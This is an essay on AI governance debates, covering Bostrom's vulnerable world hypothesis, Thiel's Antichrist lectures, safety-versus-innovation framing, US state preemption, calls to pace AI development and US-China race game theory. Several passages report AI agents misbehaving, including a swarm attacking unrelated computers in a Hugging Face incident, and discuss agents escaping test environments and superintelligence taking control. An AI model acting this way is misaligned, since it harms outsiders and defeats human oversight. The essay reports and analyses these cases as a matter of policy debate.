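In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that survival might require people to give up a great deal of freedom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed blessings or do moderate harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

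Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it, and they could not have confiscated all the glass. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In today's population, that would be more than 8,200 people, each able to destroy a city.

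Bostrom hypothesises that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing even the worst crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

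The remedy depends on who can do the damage. If individuals can, the police would have to intercept practically every attempt. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, AI monitors the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers step in when it finds some. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. If the danger comes from states, for instance because a new weapon rewards whoever strikes first, watching citizens would help little. The world would need global governance strong enough to make states comply.

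Bostrom's own example of superintelligence involves powerful competitors rather than lone individuals. A leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless. A few large developers are much easier to watch than eight billion people, so the neck cameras are not a remedy for this problem. They would become relevant if people could one day build a dangerous system on a home computer.

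Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He presents his argument as a reason for more surveillance and global governance, says other reasons might outweigh it, and gives no overall verdict. He also acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government that was taken over by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

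### Antichrist or Armageddon

Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, draws a different warning from Bostrom's paper. In a 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he discusses the Antichrist, the figure in Christian prophecy who imitates Christ and rules the world near the end of time. Novelists of the early 1900s could imagine such a ruler but could not explain how he would gain power. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons now provide an explanation. A leader could talk constantly about Armageddon and promise "peace and safety", and frightened people would accept a world state in return.

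Thiel has developed the idea in lectures since then. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), which draws on recordings of the San Francisco series, reports that he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He also counted tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system". At the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, he criticized Pope Leo XIV, who had called in his first encyclical for greater international regulation of AI. Walters (2026), in *Peter Thiel in Aspen*, quotes him as saying that the pope was "working for the Chinese Communists", because Americans might listen to the pope and China would not.

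Thiel gave his latest lectures behind closed doors in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026, and Politico obtained recordings. Tuddenham (2026), in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*, reports that Thiel accused the pope and Barack Obama of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. Thiel argued that attempts to rein in AI lead towards centralised control and a "one world government".

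In the Hoover interview, Thiel himself compares two framings, "Antichrist or Armageddon" and "One World or None", the title of a 1946 film about the atomic bomb. He considers them the same question in different words. Since nobody wants no world, the film's title leads people to choose one world, whereas "Antichrist or Armageddon" offers two evils and so encourages them to look for a third way. This is a shrewd observation, but the two questions are not equivalent in the way that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are, because the word "Antichrist" adds the claim that the world state would be evil.

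Calling regulation a step towards the Antichrist also makes a third option harder to find. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that if regulators are the Antichrist's helpers, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is well designed. He adds that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. It is reasonable to suspect self-interest, but that does not refute Thiel's argument.

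The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror* makes a more damaging criticism of Palantir's work for the US government. Thiel thinks the United States is both the main obstacle to a world state and the country most likely to become one. If so, supplying its government with powerful surveillance tools is an odd way to prevent one. Religious conservatives have doubts too. Blaze Media's *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse* asks why a ruler who had gained power through technology would then halt it, when the next invention might make him stronger. In RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*, David Gibson of Fordham University sees a fairly ordinary American evangelical worldview behind Thiel's learned references.

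### The dilemma in four premises

Together, Bostrom's fear and Thiel's produce a dilemma that neither man quite states:

1. Unchecked development of technology ends in catastrophe.
2. Only a world authority could prevent the catastrophe.
3. That authority would become a lasting tyranny.
4. Nothing lies between unchecked development and a world authority.

If all four premises are true, humanity has to choose between catastrophe and tyranny. "One World or None" leaves out the premise about tyranny, which is why it sounds like an argument for world government. A libertarian who rejects the premise about catastrophe can argue for leaving developers alone.

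The dilemma holds only if catastrophe is close to certain, and Bostrom does not claim that it is. In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that extreme scenarios make bad policy, just as extreme cases make bad law. The lack of a visible trend is only mildly reassuring, because a discovery can change things suddenly. No chart of conventional explosives would have predicted the atomic bomb. But estimates of the risk from AI range from a fraction of a percent to near certainty, and if the risk were 10 percent, unchecked development would still most likely not end in catastrophe.

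Countries already control several dangerous technologies without a world authority. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It can report violations, but it has no army and does not govern any country. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts for the fact that only nine states have nuclear weapons. These measures have sometimes failed, as when Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s and when North Korea expelled inspectors before testing its first bomb in 2006. This record is tolerable only if the world can survive a few failures.

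Aviation shows an advantage of having many regulators. Countries agree on common safety standards, but each certifies its own aircraft and can refuse to admit foreign ones. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the model two days before the United States did. If a single world regulator had hesitated as the American one did, no other could have acted first. But the comparison with superintelligence is limited, because regulators have made flying safe largely by investigating crashes, and the two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people.

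Chip controls and domestic licensing depend even less on international institutions. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, relying on the small number of companies that can make such chips or the machines that produce them. Smugglers still get some through, and China is developing its own, so the controls delay China's access to advanced chips but don't prevent it. A licensing law applies only to companies that build or sell AI in the country that passes it. But most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, so licensing systems in those two countries could cover much of the danger.

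Verified treaties come closest to what a world authority would do. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. Inspections made an important difference. The 1972 convention against biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after signing it. Large data centres are easier to find than germ laboratories because they use so much electricity, but inspectors cannot tell from the outside what a data centre is computing.

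Bostrom's best reply is that partial measures like these cover only some dangers and may not last, though he still recommends starting with them. The problem is serious for AI because better algorithms let a developer build the same system with less computing power, so a limit that once covered only giant data centres has to cover smaller and smaller machines. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want their treaty to restrict research into algorithms as well as hardware, which would limit what scientists may study. Supporters of partial measures can answer that delay has value if people use it well. Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protections are ready first.

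**Lasting tyranny.** Thiel's argument begins with Lord Acton's saying that absolute power corrupts absolutely. He adds that people could not leave a world state, which he compares to East Germany with no escape. He reads Bostrom rather loosely, attributing to him a call for "effective world government" that would also keep people from holding too diverse a set of views. Bostrom wrote of "effective global governance", which would need to settle only disputes that could devastate civilisation, and he concluded that changing people's motives would give very partial protection at best.

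But Thiel's fear has a basis in the paper. Bostrom says one dominant superpower could in theory provide the necessary control. He also says that if a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because it valued their privacy would be like a failed state that shelters terrorists.

Good design could reduce the danger. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with permission from several independent bodies and shows officials only the information they need. Thiel could reply that an authority able to overrule both Washington and Beijing could also overrule its own safeguards. This is a strong objection to a central enforcement body, but a much weaker one to a treaty whose members inspect one another and keep their own armies and courts. A member could leave such a treaty if it feared tyranny, though it could also leave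 to build superintelligence.

Bostrom also argues that some dangers might give only hours or days of warning, so governments may have to build surveillance systems in advance and keep them on standby. On Pettit's view of freedom, this already makes people less free, even if nobody turns the systems on. Bostrom accepts that it risks "turnkey totalitarianism", but he thinks a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Higgs's history gives libertarians a reason to take this argument seriously, because if governments seize the most power in emergencies, a narrow AI law passed before any disaster could be safer for freedom than whatever a frightened legislature would pass afterwards.

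Existing arrangements refute the premise that no middle option exists. Thiel's warnings suggest a subtler version, in which middle options exist but each control leads to another until there is a world state. The record gives this little support. Nuclear inspectors began work in the 1950s and have not become a government, and the missile treaty collapsed instead of growing. Partial controls seem more likely to collapse than to grow into a world state, which is closer to Bostrom's worry than to Thiel's. However, they have never been applied to a technology that improves as quickly as AI, so the record may be a poor guide.

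Thiel says that countries should negotiate trade treaties but always send negotiators who don't believe in free trade, because they will read the details and hold out for better terms. A government could usefully apply this idea to an AI treaty by sending someone who distrusts world government. That person would presumably insist on a narrow mandate, a right to leave, and a ban on using the inspectors' information for anything outside that mandate.

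### Weighing two disasters

Real choices involve probabilities, and a middle option can be best even if it guarantees neither safety nor freedom. Suppose that catastrophe and lasting tyranny are equally bad. Partial controls halve the risk of catastrophe but bring a 1 percent risk of tyranny. A world authority removes nine-tenths of the risk of catastrophe but brings a 20 percent risk of tyranny. The numbers are invented, and the table gives the combined chance of the two disasters:

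| Risk of catastrophe without controls | No controls | Partial controls | World authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 21% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 28% |

On these assumptions, partial controls are the best choice when the risk of catastrophe is between 2 and 47.5 percent. Below that range, the libertarian is right to leave developers alone, and above it, even a dangerous world authority is the better choice. If partial controls removed only a tenth of the risk, the range would shrink to between 10 and about 24 percent. People who agree about the danger of AI and the value of freedom can therefore still disagree about policy if they disagree about how well partial controls would work.

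The table favors the libertarian position in one respect, because it includes no risk of tyranny from leaving AI alone. If developers lost control of a superintelligence and it left people alive, it would still decide how much land, energy and information they could have. No election could remove it, and if it were stronger than every state, people would have nowhere to escape to. Thiel's objections to a world state apply at least as well to such a machine. A company or government that kept control of a superintelligence might be nearly as hard to resist.

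Suppose that leaving AI alone carries a 5 percent risk of tyranny from these sources, and that partial controls halve this risk too. The controls still bring their own 1 percent risk, but they are now better than no controls at every level of catastrophe risk, even zero. Czerniawski or the Idaho columnist could reply that 1 percent is far too low an estimate of the danger of giving officials such powers, or that the controls would protect large companies from competition and so concentrate power further. These are good objections to badly designed rules, and to answer them a supporter has to say who would hold the new powers and how those people could lose them.

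## Presenting safety and innovation as a trade-off

Trade-off framing presents two goals, usually safety and innovation, so that more of one means less of the other. It is common in ordinary news as well as in speeches. Revell's *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Fox Business, September 2026) ran under a headline that set those measures against critics' warning that "regulation could stifle innovation". The headline introduced readers to the two sides without explaining what any of the measures would do.

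### One line or a frontier

The "safety versus innovation" framing places every policy on a line between perfect safety and the fastest possible progress, so a step towards safety is a step away from progress. If the framing is right, people can object that a safety rule slows progress without examining what it requires.

Economists use a different picture for goals that compete for the same time and money. They plot safety against progress and draw a frontier showing the most safety achievable at each level of progress. A policy on the frontier can't be made safer without giving up some progress. A policy that wastes time or money lies inside the frontier, and changing it can increase both safety and progress or reduce both.

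Suppose that a new AI model has 80 dangerous flaws and that each month of testing finds half of those that remain. The law makes the company wait two months before release, but its engineers spend one of those months writing separate reports for different states. They test for the other month and find 40 flaws. The table compares this law with three changes to it, again using invented numbers:

| Policy | Wait before release | Time spent testing | Flaws found |
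|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | 2 months | 1 month | 40 |
| One more state demands its own report | 2.5 months | 0.5 months | 23 |
| All states accept one report, written during testing | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 52 |
| One report and longer testing | 3 months | 3 months | 70 |

The additional report delays the model's release by half a month and leads the company to find 17 fewer flaws. The shared report allows an earlier release and helps the company find more flaws. Only the last change involves a real trade-off, because the company finds 18 more flaws but releases the model a month and a half later. Each extra month of testing also finds fewer flaws than the one before, and a fourth month would find only five more. People who agree on all these numbers could still disagree about whether a fourth month would be worthwhile.

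"Innovation" can also mean several things. A commentary in Observer distinguishes slowing the development of AI from slowing its release, and compares AI companies with drug laboratories, which keep inventing compounds while regulators decide which may be sold. Similarly, researchers can work on the next AI model while users wait for the current one. However, a check before release comes too late for dangers that arise inside the AI laboratory, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment.

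### Who has to prove what

Nobody knows where the trade-off frontier between safety and innovation lies for advanced AI, so governments often have to choose a policy before they have the evidence. There are two rules of thumb for making that choice.

Under the precautionary principle, if an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Governments endorsed a mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which covers only cost-effective measures. Under stronger versions, anyone who wants to introduce a technology must first show that it is safe. Permissionless innovation instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Adam Thierer, who popularised the idea in a 2014 book of that name, argues that people should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention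 will cause serious harm.

In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. It can generally sell a dietary supplement without approval, and the agency has to show that the supplement is unsafe to remove it from the market. When studies are inconclusive, a supplement can therefore stay on sale, but a new drug cannot be sold. The burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced, because drug companies have to pay for large trials, while supplement makers have little reason to look for harm.

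Dario Amodei wants the most capable AI models regulated under a rule close to the one for drugs. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes his June essay, which compares AI with cars, aeroplanes and drugs and says governments should block or reverse a release if the model does not "meet high standards of safety". A model that no test had shown to be either safe or dangerous would presumably stay unreleased. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation also starts from uncertainty, but he concludes that it justifies researching the risks while development continues, so the same model would go on sale under his rule.

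Which default is better depends on which mistake would cost more. Let $B$ be the cost of blocking a harmless model and $H$ the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If the probability that the model is dangerous is $p$, blocking it is the cheaper policy on average when

$$pH > (1-p)B, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If releasing a dangerous model would do nine times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, a government should block any model with more than a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. If blocking a harmless model would do nine times as much harm as releasing a dangerous one, the government should block a model only when that chance exceeds 90 percent. Precaution therefore makes most sense when the possible harm is huge or permanent, and permissionless innovation makes most sense when people can easily correct mistakes.

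The formula ignores the fact that the decision can usually be revised. A three-month delay does much less harm than a permanent block and may produce the missing evidence. Strict precaution also has the same problem as giving survival absolute priority. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that regulation carries its own risks, so a strong enough version of the precautionary principle forbids the regulation too.

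### What rules can cost

Much of the argument that the trade-off is real depends on Czerniawski's point that compliance is harder for small companies. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) applies this point to the growing number of different state laws, and suggests that Anthropic asks for regulation because it gives large firms an advantage. Arithmetic supports the point about small companies, since a $1 million audit would take 10% of a start-up's $10 million budget but only 0.01% of a $10 billion budget.

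Legislators can avoid burdening start-ups by exempting small companies, and several have tried. A safety bill in Utah put its heaviest duties on developers that earn at least $500 million a year. The argument that regulation hurts start-ups is therefore weak against laws about the most powerful models, but stronger against laws that cover every business that uses AI to screen job applicants or set prices.

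Estimates of the total cost should be read with caution. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the calculation rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The CCIA therefore assumed most of the trade-off instead of measuring it.

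In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025), Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), sees no evidence that AI companies are unable to comply with existing state laws. But a company that can comply may still release fewer products because of the cost, so this does not settle whether the laws slow innovation.

A lack of safety can also slow companies down. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that after OpenAI's agents misbehaved, the company paused training on its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), Rao sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". But extra care saves time only if it prevents a longer interruption later, and nobody knows in advance whether it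 will.

### Europe as the cautionary tale

Opponents of AI rules often point to the European Union, which has strict digital laws and few large technology companies. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and listed regulation among the obstacles to growth.

At least one of these laws had a measurable downside. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, took effect midway through that period. The study found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. It estimated that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the value they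 get from apps, before counting any gain in privacy.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, thinks regulation does little to explain why Europe fell behind. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she gives other reasons. Start-ups cannot easily sell across the EU because its digital market is still divided along national lines, and they struggle to raise money because its capital markets are too. Harsh bankruptcy laws and a cautious business culture discourage people from taking risks. The United States has also been much better at attracting talented immigrants.

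The timing supports Bradford's argument. Google, Amazon and Facebook were already giants when the GDPR took effect in 2018. For most of their rise, EU law, like American law, shielded online platforms from much of the liability for what users posted.

Bradford's argument is compatible with the app study, which measures the effect of one law on one market, not the causes of a gap that opened over decades. Repealing the GDPR might bring back many small apps without producing a European Google. But the obstacles she describes could also make regulation more harmful, because a cost that a well-funded American company hardly notices might put a European start-up out of business if it cannot raise more money.

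Her main contribution to the debate is to identify options that the trade-off framing leaves out. A government could make bankruptcy less ruinous or unite its capital markets without weakening any safety rule, and these changes might help innovation more than deregulation would.

The EU has mostly debated the rules themselves. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several laws. It would postpone the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI built into products such as machinery, the delay could last until August 2028. The Commission called the package simplification and promised to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. More than 100 civil society groups called it a rollback of digital rights.

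The Commission had a better reason for the delay than either slogan suggests, since the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. Waiting for the standards might reduce safety, but it would also avoid wasted work. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to the later dates and to a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Because the deal delayed some rules and added another, it is hard to describe as simply a move toward safety or toward innovation.

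### One dial

In 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, raised the possibility that better options exist but politics cannot choose them. He was trying to explain why the economist Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, both of whom he respects, had made what he considered very poor arguments against worrying about AI. His theory was that they see a single "Dial of Progress" that controls housing, energy, medicine and AI together. In this view, any warning about AI, however narrow, turns the whole dial down, so people who want more houses and cures have to support AI as well.

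Mowshowitz compares this with the Covid pandemic. Governments could have weighed the benefits and harms of each measure separately, but people who wanted to do more and people who wanted to return to normal mostly fought as if policy had a single dial. He considers the single-dial theory incomplete but thinks such a dial exists to some extent. If he could only turn it up or down, he would turn it up, toward more progress, even though he fears that AI could kill everyone.

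If he is right, a legislator who proposes the shared report in the earlier example may well get the additional one instead. But believing the theory can also make it true, because people who think the public cannot follow careful proposals will stop making them. Mowshowitz points out that Covid policy became more sensible about masks and surfaces because some people kept supporting sensible versions of measures and opposing foolish ones. Governments have also restricted nuclear power and some kinds of genetic engineering without holding back computers, so the dials are at least partly separate.

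### Fifty rulebooks

The American fight over state AI laws began with safety and innovation presented as a trade-off. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the Republican budget bill. This was an attempt at pre-emption, the use of a national law or order to stop states from making or enforcing their own rules. He first made the moratorium a condition of a $42 billion broadband programme. After the Senate parliamentarian asked him to rewrite it, he offered states access to a new $500 million fund instead. One supporter, in a statement quoted in StateScoop, urged the country not to "shackle its AI companies with a patchwork" of state rules.

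Opponents talked more about particular groups of people than about safety in general. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, another Republican, who said that states were protecting children online and performers whose voices and faces AI could copy. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, rejected the trade-off. She wanted a federal framework that "accelerates U.S. leadership in AI while still protecting consumers", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

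In November President Trump complained of "overregulation by the States" and asked Congress to try again through the annual defence bill. The consumer group Public Citizen replied that Congress should create a "regulatory floor" instead of wiping out state laws, as Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reports. This attempt failed too, and on 11 December Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation" and that some state laws "threaten to stymie innovation".

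The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It also told the officials drafting a national law to leave state rules on child safety alone, one of the subjects Blackburn had raised against the moratorium. Even the administration no longer treated regulation as a single choice between more and less.

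A president cannot repeal state laws. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of state laws had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Direct pressure may have achieved more. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a letter the White House sent to the leader of Utah's Senate about the state's safety bill, which had passed a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, were suing over it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version relies on notices and, according to EPIC, removes many testing requirements.

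In June 2026 two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models, but would let them regulate how people use AI. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the audit requirement and the limits on states would expire together unless Congress renewed them.

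This proposal seriously tried to serve both innovation and safety, with one set of rules for developers and stricter checks than most states had. Many state legislators still disliked it. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, told a Washington panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In July, Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. In November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan proposed changing it so that states could keep any law stricter than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Congress has still not passed a law that overrides state AI rules, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that neither Fiefia nor Butler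 expects a comprehensive AI law within a year.

The "patchwork" complaint is that rules differ, so a strict national law would resolve it as well as a lenient one would. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told the same panel that the real question was whether the country has "a harmonized national approach", and Butler said that Congress should match the strongest state protections. A strict national law could in principle satisfy both. Trahan's floor might not satisfy Schruers, because states could still add different requirements above it, though few would have much reason to if the floor were high enough.

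### Slowing down together

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian countries.

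He chose his words carefully, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that a coordinated version would not sacrifice commercial advantage. This could be true for the companies. Suppose two firms share a market equally, and a firm that releases its model two months late loses a fifth of its customers to the other. Neither will want to do two extra months of testing alone. If both do it, neither loses any customers, so coordination removes the trade-off between safety and market share.

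A slowdown would still make everyone else wait longer for better models. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by his own account a slowdown could delay those cures. But he argues that it would improve safety more now than it would have in 2023. Models back then were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them, but he believes an extra year or two spent studying today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

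Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave the opposite advice three days later at a conference in San Francisco. "Run as fast as you can," he said, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). According to the business site Under30CEO, Huang reasons that AI models are complicated but ordinary software, so safety is a job for engineers, and that a company that sells an unsafe product will lose customers. He also told companies to hold back products until they were sure the products were safe, according to Antena 3's *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*. So he accepted that safety can require delay, but he wanted each company to decide for itself and saw no need for new laws.

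Huang's argument works best when customers are the ones hurt, but in the Hugging Face incident OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders, who could not punish OpenAI by cancelling a subscription. Huang also has an obvious interest in speed, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also rejected a coordinated slowdown. Satya Nadella of Microsoft took a position in between, supporting independent auditors but also wanting to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" and to keep a handful of entities from controlling it. These aims conflict with Amodei's less than they seem. Helping more hospitals and small businesses use existing models spreads the benefits without making the most capable models more capable. Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of Anthropic's main competitors, agreed with Amodei, and Altman promised to admit evaluators to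 OpenAI as well. Trump said that a slowdown would only help China.

On 29 September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, where Amodei, Huang, Zuckerberg, Musk and executives of Google and OpenAI signed a one-page accord. Nadella attended but did not sign. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, companies are expected to set up internal safety controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. The accord is not legally enforceable, though it allows for later laws.

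Each side could describe the accord in its own terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility". Huang said that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". Amodei called the accord only "a start". He had won broad support for voluntary outside checks, but no agreement on pace.

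Amodei asked for more in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also pace the most advanced AI and set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own improvement. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

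Mowshowitz doubts this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agrees that carelessness would make the risks much worse, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that competent work and moderate caution will be enough. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, no pace Amodei would accept is safe enough, and the choice becomes much closer to the one Amodei wants to avoid, between building superintelligence and not building it.

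## Adding a rival country to the choice

Race framing presents AI development as a contest with a rival country, which the home country could lose by regulating its own companies. In American debates the rival is nearly always China. A senator who accepts this framing can agree that a safety-testing law would prevent accidents at a reasonable cost and still vote against it, because it would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. She judges the law by whether it would put the United States behind if China does not follow, rather than by its merits.

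Her new question is harder for the law's supporters to answer. They could address most complaints about cost by changing the law, for instance by exempting start-ups or accepting a single report for all states. But changing an American law will not make China pass a similar one.

Talk of a race can also keep people from considering other options. Three days after Dario Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, relays both remarks from Reuters. Johnson may be right about a moratorium, but self-regulation does not follow. Mandatory testing, licensing and liability all fall between a moratorium and self-regulation, and some versions would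 delay a company by only a few weeks.

### Two games that look like a race

Whether a country can afford to go first depends partly on what its rival stands to gain. Game theorists set out such choices in payoff tables. Suppose that the United States and China can each race or restrain themselves. Each cell below gives the value of the result to the United States and then to China, with invented numbers, and higher is better. The first table is a prisoner's dilemma:

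| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China is in the same position. So both race and get 4, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. Promises to hold back are little help, because each country gains by breaking its own.

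Now suppose that advanced AI might escape its makers' control, and that an escaped system would not stop at a border. Each country that races therefore adds a danger that costs both countries 3 points. Subtracting those points turns the first table into an assurance game:

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

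Racing is still the better reply to a rival that races, since −2 is better than −3. But restraint is now the better reply to restraint, since 6 is better than 5, so once both countries are holding back, neither has a reason to start racing. Each needs to trust the other to hold back. On these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more likely than not to do the same, and otherwise it should race.

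The result depends on the size of the shared danger. If each country that races lowers both countries' payoffs by less than 2 points, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Between 2 and 4 points, it is an assurance game. Above 4, a country does better to hold back even if its rival races, because the added danger from joining in would hurt it more than falling behind. The word "race" fits all of these cases because it describes what the countries are doing without specifying what they would gain or lose by stopping.

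The remedies differ too. In the prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to punish cheating, and a penalty of between 2 and 4 points for racing would turn it into an assurance game even if there were no shared danger. Good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough in an assurance game. A politician who assumes that every race is a prisoner's dilemma will probably dismiss a hotline or an exchange of testing methods as naive, when it could let both countries slow down.

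Real governments also make this choice repeatedly, so a country may hold back this year to keep its rival's cooperation next year. That makes restraint easier, unless a government believes that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate for good, because future cooperation would then no longer be a reason to hold back.

### The regulation sacrifice

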